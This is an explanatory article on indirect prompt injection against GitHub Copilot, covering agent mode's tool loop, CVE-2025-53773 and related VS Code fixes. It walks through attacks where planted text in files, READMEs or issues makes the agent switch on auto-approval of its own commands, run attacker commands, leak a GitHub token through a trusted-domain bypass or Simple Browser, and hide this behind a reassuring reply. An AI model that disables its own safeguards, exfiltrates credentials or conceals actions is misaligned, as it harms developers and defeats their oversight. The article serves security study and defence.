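# Prompt injection exploits against GitHub Copilot in editors and repositories

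## How Copilot reads untrusted text and acts on it

GitHub Copilot is an AI coding assistant from GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting service. It began in 2021 as an autocomplete tool for code. It later gained a chat window, and it now includes agents, which are language models that read and edit files, run commands and call outside services to finish a task. Much of what Copilot reads comes from people its user doesn't know, and can include bug reports on public projects, comments on proposed changes and online documentation. If this material contains instructions written for the model, the model may carry them out with the user's access. This is called indirect prompt injection, and since 2024 researchers have used it to make Copilot run an attacker's code or leak private data.

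### The forms of Copilot

GitHub Copilot is the name of several programs, which differ in what they can access. Copilot Chat in VS Code, Microsoft's free code editor, answers questions about the workspace, which is the project folder open in the editor and its settings files. In agent mode, the model can also make tool calls, which are structured requests that the editor carries out, such as reading or editing a file, running a terminal command or fetching a web page. The tools run on the developer's machine under the developer's account. Agent mode has also been generally available in Visual Studio, Microsoft's larger development environment, since June 2025. Both editors can connect to MCP servers, programs that offer tools or data to a model through the Model Context Protocol. Microsoft (2025) notes that, with GitHub's own MCP server, the agent can retrieve and create issues (the bug reports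 and requests attached to a repository) on the user's behalf.

Chat on github.com runs in the browser and is available on every page of the site. Users can ask it about a repository, an issue or a pull request (a proposed change to the code). The model can fetch more material to answer, including repository data and Bing search results. It operates with the signed-in user's access, so it can read private repositories that the user can open. It has no access to files on the user's computer, but it can hand a task to the coding agent described below.

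A Codespace is a cloud virtual machine that GitHub sets up for work on one repository. The developer opens it in a browser or from VS Code, and agent mode works there much as it does on a laptop. Hostile code that runs in a Codespace stays off the developer's own computer, so GitHub recommends Codespaces for risky work. However, the Codespace holds a GITHUB_TOKEN, a credential that GitHub issues for access to the repository.

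The Copilot coding agent, which GitHub has since renamed Copilot cloud agent, runs without an open editor. A developer assigns it an issue, mentions it in a pull request comment or starts it from Chat. It then works in a temporary environment on GitHub's servers and can open a pull request with the result. According to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, it can change only the repository in which the task started, and by default it can read context only from there. It can push to only one branch and cannot approve or merge its own pull request. A firewall is meant to prevent exfiltration, the transfer of private data to a place an attacker can read.

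GitHub also controls what reaches the coding agent. Only users with write access to the repository can start it, and GitHub never passes it comments from anyone else. A filter removes hidden text such as HTML comments, which a browser does not display but a model would read. However, the write-access rule for comments does not cover the body of an issue. A stranger can write an issue, and once a maintainer assigns it to the agent, the agent takes the stranger's text as its task. A newer feature, Copilot automations, can start the agent automatically, for example whenever an issue appears in a private repository. According to GitHub's *About Copilot automations*, these runs ignore events from users without write access unless the person who sets up the automation opts in.

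Copilot CLI runs in the developer's terminal, where it edits files, executes shell commands, and can open or merge pull requests on github.com. At the start of a session, it asks whether the developer trusts the files in the current folder and its subfolders. It normally works within those folders, but GitHub describes this limit as heuristic and does not guarantee that it protects every file outside them. With approvals switched off, Copilot CLI can read any file and run any shell command that its user can.

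### One request in agent mode

GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* is the most detailed public account of how agent mode handles a request. A GitHub researcher published it in August 2025 after finding several exploitable flaws in agent mode. In its example, a developer has connected VS Code to the GitHub MCP server and asks what a particular issue contains.

Before sending a developer's question to the Copilot servers, VS Code adds relevant files from the open project, some information about the user and the files in use, and the definitions of all the tools available to the model. It sends all of this as one structured request in which every message has a role. The "system" message holds Copilot's standing instructions, and the "user" message holds the developer's question.

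The model cannot open the issue itself, so it replies with a tool call for `get_issue`, which VS Code runs on the MCP server. The server returns the issue, and VS Code adds it to the conversation as a message with the role "tool". VS Code then sends the conversation back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer instead of another tool call.

The trouble can start with that second request, because the model generates its next step from an input that contains a stranger's text along with the developer's question and the full list of tools. Nothing in the loop requires the next tool call to relate to what the developer asked. If text in the issue causes the model to ask for an unrelated file, VS Code receives an ordinary read request.

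VS Code's *Choose an agent harness* schedules the built-in runtime that ran this loop in 2025 for removal in February 2027. The replacement shares a runtime with Copilot CLI and keeps the same basic cycle. According to VS Code's current *Understand AI agents*, the result of each tool call still returns to the model as context for its next action.

### Why message roles do not separate data from instructions

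VS Code's request keeps the system and user messages, which carry instructions, separate from the tool message, which carries data. According to GitHub, the server then combines all the messages into a single text prompt before the model processes them. After that, the distinction between instructions and data depends on the model's training, which makes the model more likely to follow some parts of the text than others, but the model can still act on the rest.

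GitHub contrasts prompts with SQL, the language of database queries. Because SQL has a fixed grammar, a program can give the database a query and a customer's name separately, and the name can never become a command. Prompts have no such grammar. The researcher found that models tended to treat text in a tool message as part of Copilot's system prompt if it imitated that prompt, even with an extra instruction in the middle.

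Planted instructions did not always work at first, and the researcher had to adjust the wording. But the researcher could divert GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, all leading models in mid-2025, from the user's request. Claude Sonnet 4 seemed the best trained to resist, but the researcher could still get reliable results with it. VS Code also set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to 0. This suits programming because it makes answers more consistent, but it also means that an injection that has worked once is likely to work again.

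Developers can train models to rank their sources, with the system prompt first, the user second and tool output last. The survey *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) concludes that such training reduces attacks but does not eliminate them.

### Who can plant the text

Microsoft's *Protecting against indirect prompt injection attacks in MCP* (2025) gives the usual definition of indirect prompt injection. An attacker embeds instructions in external content, such as a document, web page or email, and the AI system that processes the content mistakes them for commands from its user. The attack is called indirect because the attacker doesn't type into the chat. The victim does, and may have asked only for a summary.

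Anyone with a free GitHub account can normally open an issue, comment on one or propose a change in a public repository, and the text appears without the owner's approval. Maloyan and Namiot place an attacker with this access at the lowest of their three capability levels, which covers people who can write issues, pull requests and web pages but have no access to private repositories.

Getting text into someone else's project files is harder, because a maintainer has to accept the change. An attacker can avoid that step by publishing their own repository and waiting for people to download it. The attacker then controls its README, its code comments and its `copilot-instructions.md`, a file that gives Copilot standing guidance for a project.

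Attackers can also put instructions in the description of an MCP server's tool, a technique Microsoft calls tool poisoning. VS Code sends tool definitions with the request, so the model reads the description before it calls any tool. The operator of a hosted server can also change a description after the user has approved the tool.

### Confirmation prompts

Because the model is an unreliable filter, VS Code's primary defence in 2025 was the confirmation prompt, a dialog that shows the user a tool call and waits for approval before the tool runs. At the time of GitHub's audit, VS Code always asked before it installed an extension or ran a tool from an MCP server. It also asked before fetching a web page, unless the address was on a list of trusted domains. It did not ask before reading a file, since a dialog for every read would have been tedious. It wrote edits to disk first and then asked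 the user to keep or undo them. According to Microsoft, Visual Studio asks before running terminal commands or any tool that is not built in.

These dialogs offer limited protection because the hostile text arrives after the developer has approved the tool call that reads it. In the example above, the developer would have been asked to approve `get_issue` and would have had every reason to accept, since answering their question required reading the issue. After that, protection depends on whether the next tool call also requires approval.

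Under the current rules, described in VS Code's *Manage approvals and permissions*, the default level runs common read-only terminal commands automatically but requires approval for risky ones such as `rm`, which deletes files. Users can save an approval for a command, website or folder. At the "Assisted" level, a second model assesses each tool call and sends the user only the calls it does not approve. "Allow all" turns off approval prompts for one session, and the auto-approve setting, nicknamed "YOLO mode", turns them off in every workspace.

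In sessions on the new runtime, VS Code prompts the user for approval before a web fetch contacts a site, but not again before the model reads the fetched content. The old runtime has a separate approval for each step.

Copilot CLI similarly runs searches, file reads and read-only shell commands without a prompt, but needs approval for file edits, destructive commands and web addresses, according to GitHub's *Allowing and denying tool use*. GitHub's *Application card* for its agents describes a stricter rule, where every action needs a prompt, but the tool-use documentation is more specific. An approval can also cover more than the user expects. Someone who lets Copilot CLI delete one file with `rm`, and accepts the option to approve that tool for the rest of the session, has also approved every later `rm` command in that session.

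VS Code's developers call automatic approval of terminal commands "a best-effort convenience, not a security boundary", because a disguised command can evade the rules. VS Code's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents* also describes approval fatigue, in which people who click through dozens of dialogs stop reading them. The documentation therefore recommends a sandbox, which uses the operating system to limit the files and network addresses that a command can reach. However, the sandbox does not cover the agent's built-in tools for reading and editing files, and it allows outbound network access unless the user restricts it.

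### Workspace Trust

Workspace Trust applies to a whole folder rather than a single tool call. A project can contain settings and task definitions that make the editor run programs, so just opening a malicious project could be dangerous. Under the current defaults in VS Code's *Workspace Trust*, a new folder opens in Restricted Mode, which disables AI agents, tasks and debugging, and blocks the terminal by default. Restricted Mode also ignores certain workspace settings and disables or limits extensions that have not declared support for it. The user can trust the folder from a banner, which lifts the restrictions. VS Code trusts Codespaces automatically.

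Once the user trusts a folder, the protection is gone, and MCP servers that the project configures can start without a separate prompt. In Visual Studio Magazine's *VS Code Team Member Blames User Trust Decisions in Repo Based Attacks* (2026), a VS Code team member who goes by Tyriar defends this design, arguing that running code from the folder is the purpose of a development environment. That is a fair answer for a stranger's repository, which the user can inspect before trusting. It does not help with the issue example, where the developer has good reason to trust their own project and the hostile text comes in from github.com through a tool.

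### CVE entries and CVSS scores

Several of the Copilot flaws, such as CVE-2025-53773, which Microsoft patched in August 2025, have a CVE number, a public identifier for one software vulnerability. The number starts with a year, and the digits after it carry no meaning. Microsoft and GitHub can both assign numbers for their own products. An entry normally names the affected product and versions, briefly describes the flaw and links to the vendor's notice. A flaw can have an entry even if nobody has used it against real victims. Companies often repair hosted services such as github.com without issuing a number, so a flaw without one may still be serious.

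Many entries also carry a CVSS score from 0 to 10. In version 3.1 of the system, scores from 4.0 count as Medium, from 7.0 as High and from 9.0 as Critical. The base score adds two parts. For a flaw whose effects stay within the vulnerable component's own security boundary, they are:

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

C, I and A stand for the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, each worth at most 0.56. The other four factors are where the attack comes from (AV), how complex it is (AC), what privileges the attacker needs (PR) and whether a user has to do something (UI). For a flaw that gives an attacker full control after the victim opens a malicious project, impact is 5.87. With a "local" attack vector, low complexity, no privileges needed and a user action required, exploitability is 8.22 × 0.55 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62,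 or 1.83. The sum, rounded up to one decimal place, is 7.8. The same flaw with a "network" vector would score 8.8.

CVSS uses "local" for attacks that work through a file the victim opens, even if the attacker is remote. Microsoft can therefore score a flaw as local and still label it remote code execution, which means that an attacker with no prior access can run code on the victim's machine. The formula also has no term for how often a model follows a planted instruction, so an injection that succeeds once in ten attempts can receive the same score as one that succeeds every time.

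## Code execution through an edited settings file (CVE-2025-53773)

The score of 7.8 worked out above is for CVE-2025-53773. In June 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger found that text planted in a project could make Copilot's agent mode turn off its own confirmation prompts and then run an attacker's command. He reported this to Microsoft on 29 June and later described it in *GitHub Copilot*, a post on his blog, Embrace The Red. Markus Vervier of the security company Persistent Security independently found much the same attack. Both men demonstrated it, and Microsoft knew of no attack on real victims when it published the flaw on 12 August 2025.

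### From planted text to a terminal command

Rehberger noticed that agent mode could create and change files in the workspace without asking, and that it saved every change straight to disk. He then looked for VS Code features that depend on settings inside the project folder, since the agent could change those too. He found the auto-approve setting, then called `chat.tools.autoApprove`. Setting it to true in a project's `.vscode/settings.json` file let the agent run shell commands and browse the web without confirmation. VS Code labelled the setting experimental, but it came with the ordinary release and worked on Windows, macOS and Linux.

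Some developers wanted this setting. Two weeks before Rehberger contacted Microsoft, Visual Studio Magazine's *Quick Tip for Faster Vibe Coding with Agentic AI in VS Code* (2025) reported that Thomas Dohmke, then GitHub's chief executive, had pointed users to it in reply to someone who complained about clicking "Continue" all day. Microsoft's documentation warned that the setting removed the user's chance to cancel destructive actions. That warning was for people deciding whether to turn the setting on, but in Rehberger's attack the model turned it on.

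The attack runs as follows:

1. The attacker plants instructions in something that Copilot will read. Rehberger used a source code file because it was the easiest to test, but a web page, a GitHub issue or the response from an MCP server could carry the same text.
2. The developer asks Copilot about that content in agent mode.
3. The model follows the planted instructions and calls the edit tool, which adds the auto-approve line to `.vscode/settings.json`. If the project has no such file or folder, the agent creates them.
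4. VS Code applies the new setting immediately.
5. The model calls the terminal tool, and VS Code runs the attacker's command without showing a dialog.

Rehberger gives the path as `~/.vscode/settings.json` in his list of steps, which would normally mean a folder in the user's home directory. The rest of his post refers to the project's settings file, and GitHub also describes the file as being in the project. The location matters for the patch history below because VS Code restricted edits outside the workspace before it restricted edits to settings files inside it.

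In the basic demonstration, which Rehberger recorded on Windows and macOS, the command opened the calculator, a common harmless stand-in for malicious code. The planted text can include conditions, so one file can make the model choose a different command for each operating system. Rehberger also had Copilot download malware and connect the computer to a command-and-control server, from which an attacker can direct many infected machines. This showed that the attacker could access everything the developer's account could, including source code and saved credentials.

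The attack worked only if the developer used agent mode in a folder where Copilot could run and asked Copilot something that brought the planted text into the conversation. Restricted Mode would have stopped the attack in an untrusted project, but not in one the developer had trusted. GitHub also recommends running the agent in a Docker container, an isolated environment on the developer's machine. The attack could still succeed there, but the command would run inside the container.

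### Why VS Code showed no dialog in time

VS Code wrote edits to disk before asking the user to keep or undo them, so "the 'keep' option does nothing", as GitHub's researcher put it. GitHub described this order as intentional. The agent changes several files step by step, and later steps may depend on earlier ones. This is fairly safe for ordinary source code, because a bad edit does nothing until someone runs the program. But VS Code watches its settings file and reloads it after each change. Clicking "undo" could restore the old file, but the command might already have run.

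VS Code let the agent edit workspace files without approval but required approval for terminal commands. The auto-approve setting, which could remove that requirement, was stored in a workspace file, so the agent could turn it on and then run commands without the user's approval.

Either design choice would have been much less dangerous without the other. If VS Code had required approval before applying the edit, the developer would have seen a line that disabled confirmations, in a file that had nothing to do with their question. If the agent had been unable to change that setting, the planted text could still have caused an unwanted edit, but not one that let the agent run terminal commands without confirmation.

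Rehberger regards this as a common design flaw in coding agents. He had described the same flaw in Amp, another coding agent, a few days earlier, and he recommends that security reviews check whether an agent can change its own configuration. When Microsoft asked him for more information, he found other files in the project folder that could lead to code execution. One was `.vscode/tasks.json`, which defines commands for the editor to run. An attacker could also add a malicious MCP server to the configuration. A GitHub researcher made a similar edit to an MCP server's settings in the audit covered in the next section. Developers who use several agents in one project face a related risk, since one agent could rewrite another's list of permitted commands.

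Moving the auto-approve setting out of the project would therefore have closed only one of these routes. Rehberger preferred a broader fix, in which a person would approve each change before the agent wrote it, as many other editors already required.

### Vervier's attack and the models tested

Persistent Security's *Part III* describes an attack that starts from a README. The company added instructions for the model to the README of a small project with no malicious code. A developer then cloned the project, opened Copilot in VS Code and asked it to "Review this code". Copilot read the README along with the code, changed the VS Code settings to allow commands, and then opened the calculator.

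A careful developer might ask Copilot to review an unfamiliar project before running any of its code. In this attack, that request was enough to run the attacker's command.

Persistent Security's simplified example uses a setting called `github.copilot.agent.autoApproveCommands`, whereas the setting is `chat.tools.autoApprove` in Rehberger's and GitHub's accounts and in the VS Code release notes. The different name may be part of the simplification, as the company notes that its real exploit needed more persuasive prompting than the printed example. The underlying method is the same as Rehberger's.

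Persistent Security ran its main demonstration with Claude Sonnet 4 and reports success with GPT-4.1, Gemini and other models. It also reports that the attack still worked when disguised in various ways, including by translation into other languages, which would make it hard to catch with a filter that looks for particular phrases. Neither the company nor Rehberger gives a number of attempts or a success rate, so their results show that the attack could work on several leading models of mid-2025, but not how often it did.

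According to Persistent Security, the attack is most immediate in agent mode, but unauthorised changes to configuration files can also happen in edit mode, where the user asks Copilot to change chosen files. The company considered the attack only a possibility in ask mode, which is for questions.

Persistent Security and GitHub differ on how likely a victim would be to notice the attack. Persistent Security expected that the user would probably notice too late, because Copilot's log showed the change only after VS Code had applied it. GitHub considered attacks through file edits more noticeable than the others its researcher had found, because the changes are clearly visible in the editor. These views are compatible, since the developer could see the edit and investigate it, but only after it was too late to prevent the attack.

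Persistent Security reported the problem to Microsoft and GitHub in June 2025, and also to GitLab, a rival code-hosting service whose Duo assistant had a related weakness. GitLab fixed the weakness before opening the Duo Agent Platform to the public. Microsoft confirmed it could reproduce Rehberger's attack and told him a few weeks later that it was already tracking the issue.

A third researcher, Ari Marzouk, found a different way to achieve code execution, which Microsoft filed under the same CVE number. Microsoft's advisory, *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), credits all three and spells Marzouk's name "Marzuk".

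### Instructions that the developer cannot see

Anyone who reads the file can notice instructions written in a plain code comment. Rehberger therefore made a version of the attack with invisible text, using Unicode characters that the model receives but the editor does not display as readable words. This version completed the whole chain several times in his tests.

In 2025, the invisible version of the exploit was less effective than the visible one. Rehberger reports that invisible instructions often made the exploit very unreliable, that models commonly refused to follow them, and that some models were not vulnerable to them at all. VS Code also typically displays a warning when a file contains invisible characters. Rehberger expects these attacks to improve.

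Persistent Security's published example hides the text more simply, in an HTML comment. A developer who opens the README in the editor can still see the comment, so this method depends on the developer not reading the file there.

### The claim that the attack could spread between repositories

Rehberger and Persistent Security both warned that the flaw could support a self-spreading attack. Persistent Security called it "wormable", meaning that malicious code could use it to copy itself from one victim to the next. The two warnings involve different mechanisms and rest on different evidence.

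In Rehberger's version, the attacker first gains code execution on a developer's machine and installs ordinary malware. The malware then writes the planted instructions into the developer's other Git projects and commits the changes, or even force-pushes them to the shared repositories. It could also plant them in document collections that AI systems search for answers. Other developers who download the infected projects and ask Copilot about them become victims in turn. Rehberger demonstrated the code execution and the malware download, but not the spread to a second developer. The remaining steps are conventional, since malware running under a developer's account can usually change their files and use their saved Git credentials.

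Persistent Security proposed that the model could do the copying itself. The planted text would tell Copilot to insert the same instructions into every file it processed afterwards, for example while reorganising code or writing documentation. The company's video shows an injection that starts in a Git submodule, a repository nested inside another project, and spreads to the main repository. This is evidence that text can cross from one repository to another, but both repositories were open together in one project, so the video does not show that an injection could spread across many teams. When the company published its post, it had promised a full self-replicating proof of concept but not yet released one.

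For the attack to continue through either mechanism, someone must accept or overlook the infected change, another developer must download it and ask Copilot a question that leads it to read the injected text, and the model must again follow the instructions in it. Persistent Security compared the threat with Melissa, Code Red and SQL Slammer, which it described as worms that spread without user intervention, but its own demonstration needed a developer to type a request. Melissa is the closest match of the three because it also depended on user action, since people had to open an infected document.

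The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) assessed the flaw on 13 August 2025, and its assessment appears in the official CVE record, MITRE's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025). CISA rated the technical impact as "total" but answered "no" to whether attackers could automate exploitation. This fits the published evidence better than the comparison with Code Red does. A successful attack could do severe damage to one developer, but rapid spread between repositories was still a projection.

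### What Microsoft fixed in August 2025

Rehberger wrote that Microsoft had fixed the problem in its August Patch Tuesday, the company's monthly release of security updates. The official records support this for Visual Studio, but his demonstrations used VS Code, a separate program.

According to MITRE's record, Microsoft reserved the CVE number on 9 July 2025 and published the entry on 12 August. The record lists only Visual Studio 2022 as affected, from version 17.14.0 and before 17.14.12. In its advisory, Microsoft gives version 17.14.12 as the only fix, classifies the flaw as command injection, and explains that the user has to trigger the payload in the application. The advisory does not describe the settings file or any other mechanism. Microsoft revised it on 5 and 8 September, both times only to change the acknowledgements. MITRE's record still listed only Visual Studio after its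 latest update in February 2026. Persistent Security also described the August patch as one for Visual Studio.

A company that searched its computers for the products listed under CVE-2025-53773 would find old copies of Visual Studio but miss VS Code, the editor in which Rehberger and Vervier demonstrated the attack.

Microsoft's advisory also gives a secondary CVSS score of 6.8, which accounts for current conditions. It is lower than 7.8 because Microsoft had released an official fix and rated the available exploit code as "unproven". Microsoft never changed the "unproven" rating, although Rehberger had published videos of a working attack. Microsoft considered exploitation "less likely" and had seen none. CISA also recorded no exploitation, but made that assessment only a day after publication.

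VS Code 1.103, released on 7 August, did not clearly stop this attack. According to Visual Studio Code's *July 2025 (version 1.103)* (2025), the editor began asking users to trust an MCP server the first time the server started after a change to its configuration. This addressed the MCP route that Rehberger had mentioned to Microsoft. The release also reorganised the rules for automatically approving individual terminal commands, but those rules are separate from the setting Rehberger used, which approved every kind of tool call. The new chat features in the release notes do not include any confirmation for edits to settings files.

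The clearest account of VS Code later that month is GitHub's post about its audit, which GitHub Security Lab (2025) announced on 25 August, almost two weeks after Patch Tuesday. GitHub credited Rehberger and Vervier with reporting attacks based on immediate file changes, and said VS Code no longer let the agent edit files outside the workspace. That restriction would not have stopped Rehberger's attack, because `.vscode/settings.json` is inside the workspace. GitHub said mandatory confirmation for sensitive files was "coming soon" and so far available only in Insiders, the test version of VS Code.

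Microsoft most likely fixed Visual Studio on 12 August and released the corresponding protection to ordinary VS Code users on 11 September, in version 1.104. It may have blocked the attack in VS Code earlier without announcing it. The release notes for version 1.103's two small updates mostly link to lists of resolved issues, and Rehberger does not specify which product or version he meant when he called the flaw fixed. If Microsoft made no earlier change, the attack was public for about a month while the stable version of VS Code lacked the matching check. The CVE record already linked to Rehberger's post by 13 August.

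### Version 1.104

The main change in version 1.104 was that the agent now asks before it edits certain files (Visual Studio Code, *August 2025 (version 1.104)*, 2025). By default, these include files in common system folders, files outside the workspace and "dotfiles", whose names start with a full stop and which often hold configuration. Users can change the list through the `chat.tools.edits.autoApprove` setting. GitHub (2025) presented the feature to Copilot customers as an additional layer of safety. The release notes mention the danger of malicious edits to configuration files but do not connect the new check to CVE-2025-53773.

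For these files, the user sees the proposed changes in chat and can reject them before they reach the disk. VS Code would now pause at the third step of Rehberger's attack and show the user the line that turns on auto-approval.

According to a later change to the Visual Studio Code documentation, the editor still applies most workspace edits before asking the user to review them. This keeps agent mode fast but leaves some risk. Many developers run tools that rebuild or test the program whenever a source file changes. GitHub had warned that any process monitoring files could pick up the agent's edits before the user reviewed them, and a planted edit to ordinary code could take effect this way.

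Version 1.104 also changed the auto-approve setting. VS Code's developers had noticed that people were enabling it "without thinking deeply enough about the consequences", some in the mistaken belief that automatic approval of terminal commands required it. So they renamed the setting `chat.tools.global.autoApprove` and did not carry over anyone's existing choice, which brought back confirmation prompts until users enabled it again. The first attempt to use the setting now brings up a warning, which the release notes call "deservedly scary-looking", with an option to back out.

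The new name was a weak defence against prompt injection, since an attacker could read it in the release notes and update the planted text. But because the update didn't migrate the old setting, any old line that an earlier attack had added to a project stopped working. The warning was a stronger obstacle, because even after the setting was edited, a dialog appeared before the first unapproved command ran.

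The release also required users to opt in before VS Code approved any terminal commands automatically, and it let organisations disable automatic approval. VS Code also began to warn users when the agent tried to download content with commands such as `curl` or `wget`, because downloaded pages are a common source of planted instructions.

### Two ways around the new check

The check for sensitive files also had flaws. On 9 October 2025, Visual Studio Code's *September 2025 (version 1.105)* (2025) announced security updates to the Copilot Chat extension. On 11 November, the developers published two advisories describing how a prompt-injected agent could edit files such as `.vscode/settings.json` without triggering the check.

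GitHub's *Sensitive file editing guard bypass* (2025) covers CVE-2025-62222. The check protected existing files from modification but did not protect new files in the same way. The omission was serious because many projects have no `.vscode/settings.json` file, and Rehberger had already noted in August that his attack would create the file if it was missing. Version 0.32.5 of the Copilot Chat extension extended the check to new files.

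The other flaw, CVE-2025-62449, involved the file paths that the model passes to the edit tool. STAR Labs' *Visual Studio Code CoPilot Chat Extension* (2025) lists it as a path traversal flaw, in which a specially written path can lead to a file that the program should have protected. According to a second GitHub advisory with the same title, the developers fixed it by validating the paths. One field in that advisory gives 0.32.0 as the corrected version, but the text gives 0.32.5, so 0.32.5 is the safer minimum.

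The severity scores are hard to compare. CVE-2025-62449 scored 6.8, partly because Microsoft judged that the attacker needed some existing privileges. CVE-2025-62222 scored 8.8, one point higher than CVE-2025-53773, because its advisory lists the attack vector as "network" rather than "local". All the other base factors are the same, so the higher score does not mean that the flaw let an attacker do more.

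According to STAR Labs, Microsoft knew of no exploitation of CVE-2025-62449 and considered exploitation less likely. As a workaround, the advisories recommend keeping untrusted content away from the agent, which is difficult because users routinely ask it to read other people's issues and code.

Code execution from a cloned project also remained possible after these fixes. In December 2025, the researcher veganmosfet (2025) demonstrated it again in *RCE via Indirect Prompt Injection in VSCode with Github Copilot*, using instructions in a README and a request for a summary. The attack starts almost the same way as Vervier's and ends similarly, but that does not establish that the agent edited a settings file.

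### Limits on the auto-approve setting since 2025

The auto-approve setting still exists, but VS Code now recommends skipping approvals for a single session unless the user needs to skip them everywhere. It offers the commands `/yolo` and `/autoApprove` for skipping them in one session. With this limit, skipping approvals in one harmless project does not turn them off in the next.

Companies have also been able to take the choice away from individual users since June 2026, when GitHub's *Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls* (2026) introduced `disableBypassPermissionsMode`. An administrator sets this control once in a central repository, and Copilot applies it to everyone with a Business or Enterprise licence from that company. According to GitHub's *Enterprise managed settings reference*, the control turns off `chat.tools.global.autoApprove` in VS Code and prevents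 anyone from turning it back on.

This directly addresses the weakness that Rehberger exploited, because a file that the agent can edit no longer has final control over auto-approval. It is less complete in Copilot CLI, where it blocks options that remove all approvals at once, such as `--yolo` and `--allow-all`, but a user can still start the program with `--allow-all-tools`, which lets every tool run without a prompt.

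## Three flaws GitHub found in its own audit of agent mode

The GitHub post that credited Rehberger and Vervier was mainly about a separate investigation by Michael Stepankin, a security researcher at GitHub. He examined the Copilot Chat extension to see whether he could make a model do something harmful in agent mode without triggering a confirmation prompt. He searched the tools that VS Code offered to the model for any that could run code or expose private data, and found three ways to misuse them. Two leaked a GitHub token from the developer's computer, and the third ran a command on that computer. GitHub published his account on 25 August 2025, after he had worked with the VS Code team on fixes.

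In each case, Stepankin wrote instructions in a GitHub issue and then asked Copilot about that issue. He demonstrated all three exploits in the editor on his own machine, although The Stack, a technology news site, called the attack theoretical. GitHub mentions no victims.

### A trusted name in the wrong part of an address

The March 2025 version of VS Code introduced a tool for reading web pages. According to Microsoft's *March 2025 (version 1.99)* (2025), agent mode can use this tool without the developer asking for it. Reading a page can also send data out, because the server receives the page's full address, including any text the model has added to the end.

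VS Code asked for confirmation before it contacted a site, unless the site was on a list of trusted domains. By default, the list contained the developer's own computer (`localhost`), Microsoft's link-shortening domain `aka.ms`, and the subdomains of `github.com`, `microsoft.com` and two other Microsoft domains. Some entries were patterns such as `https://*.github.com`, where the asterisk stands for any text.

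To apply such a pattern safely, a program first has to parse the address, or split it into its parts. The part between the double slash and the next single slash is the host, which determines where the request goes. VS Code skipped this step and compared the address with the pattern as plain text. GitHub gives a harmless example of an address that passed the check:

`http://example.com/.github.com/xyz`

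The host is `example.com`, so the request doesn't go to GitHub. The rest is a path on that site, and any site's owner can create a folder named `.github.com`. But the text matches the pattern `*.github.com` if the asterisk can stand for `example.com/`. A check of the host alone would have found no match.

In Stepankin's demonstration, the planted text led the model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, to read a Copilot configuration file containing a GitHub token. VS Code didn't require approval to read files. The model then added the token to an address on Stepankin's site, with `.github.com` in the path, and called the page-fetching tool. VS Code treated the address as trusted and sent the request.

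The developer saw no confirmation prompt. The planted text also made the model end with a brief reassurance instead of a summary of the issue, so the reply did not reveal what had happened. GitHub does not specify what the stolen token could access. According to VS Code's current security guide, stopping the agent does not undo a completed network request. Someone who discovered such a leak would therefore have to revoke the token.

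### How VS Code changed the page-fetching tool

On 13 May 2025, more than three months before GitHub's post, Microsoft fixed a flaw that matches this one. Microsoft's *Visual Studio Code Security Feature Bypass Vulnerability* (2025) covers the flaw, CVE-2025-21264, which let an attacker bypass the trusted-domain check and obtain a token. Microsoft scored it 7.1 and knew of no exploitation. The link to Stepankin is an inference, because GitHub's post gives no CVE number and Microsoft credits an anonymous finder. The inference is strong, because FreeBSD's *vscode -- security feature bypass vulnerability* (2025) quotes the VS Code developers, whose description of the same CVE includes the page-fetching tool, prompt injection and a badly matched address pattern.

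VS Code 1.100.1 included the fix for the editor. On 17 June, Microsoft added the Copilot Chat extension to the list of affected products and gave version 0.27.2 as the fix. Anyone who had relied on the original advisory might have updated the editor but not the extension.

The developers also stopped using the trusted-domain list for Chat, which they decided needed stricter treatment. Microsoft's advisory, *VS Code*, explains that the list also controlled whether the editor asked before opening a link in the user's browser. Treating Chat more strictly makes sense because the model can write private data into an address, whereas a link that a person clicks usually contains only what its author put there.

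After the change, VS Code required confirmation of each address once per session, whatever its domain. Chat also stopped displaying remote images, which can leak data in the same way. In June the developers added a warning about prompt injection to the page-fetching dialog, according to Microsoft's *May 2025 (version 1.101)* (2025).

VS Code has since gone back to letting the agent contact trusted domains without asking in sessions on the old runtime, but it still requires separate approval for the returned content. Visual Studio Magazine's *VS Code 1.106 Adds Agent HQ, New Security Controls* (2025) reported that in November VS Code introduced approvals before and after a tool runs. The new runtime can save an approval for a single host. Approving `https://example.com` there does not cover its subdomains or the unencrypted `http` version, though users can still write broader patterns in their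 settings.

Models sometimes tried to use the same tool with `file://` addresses, which point to files on the computer, and the developers added support for this in July 2025, according to Microsoft's *June 2025 (version 1.102)* (2025). *CVE-2025-66389* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), describes a different flaw in Copilot 1.372.0 that let the tool read files outside the workspace without approval through such an address, and gives it a score of 7.5. The July change probably made this possible, although the entry does not discuss the flaw's origin. An attacker would still have needed a way to send the contents out.

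OSV's *Claude Code has a Domain Validation Bypass* (2026) describes a similar flaw in Anthropic's coding agent, which checked whether an address started with trusted text. Such a check can accept `https://github.com.example.com`, which starts with `https://github.com` but belongs to the owner of `example.com`.

### The Simple Browser leak

Stepankin then found another way to send out the token, through VS Code's Simple Browser, which displays web pages inside the editor. It was described as a tool for testing local websites, but it could also open outside ones, and the agent could use it without a confirmation prompt.

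The planted text again led the model to read the token file and then open a page on Stepankin's site in the Simple Browser, with the token in the address. This attack needed no disguised domain because VS Code did not check the destination. The planted text included a condition that the date was 28 May 2025, which suggests the exploit still worked two weeks after Microsoft fixed the trusted-domain flaw.

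A developer might have noticed an unfamiliar page opening in the editor, but by then Stepankin's server would have received the token. The page itself was less dangerous because VS Code isolated its content from the rest of the editor. VS Code now requires the user's confirmation before the tool opens a new address. GitHub gives neither a CVE number nor a version for this fix.

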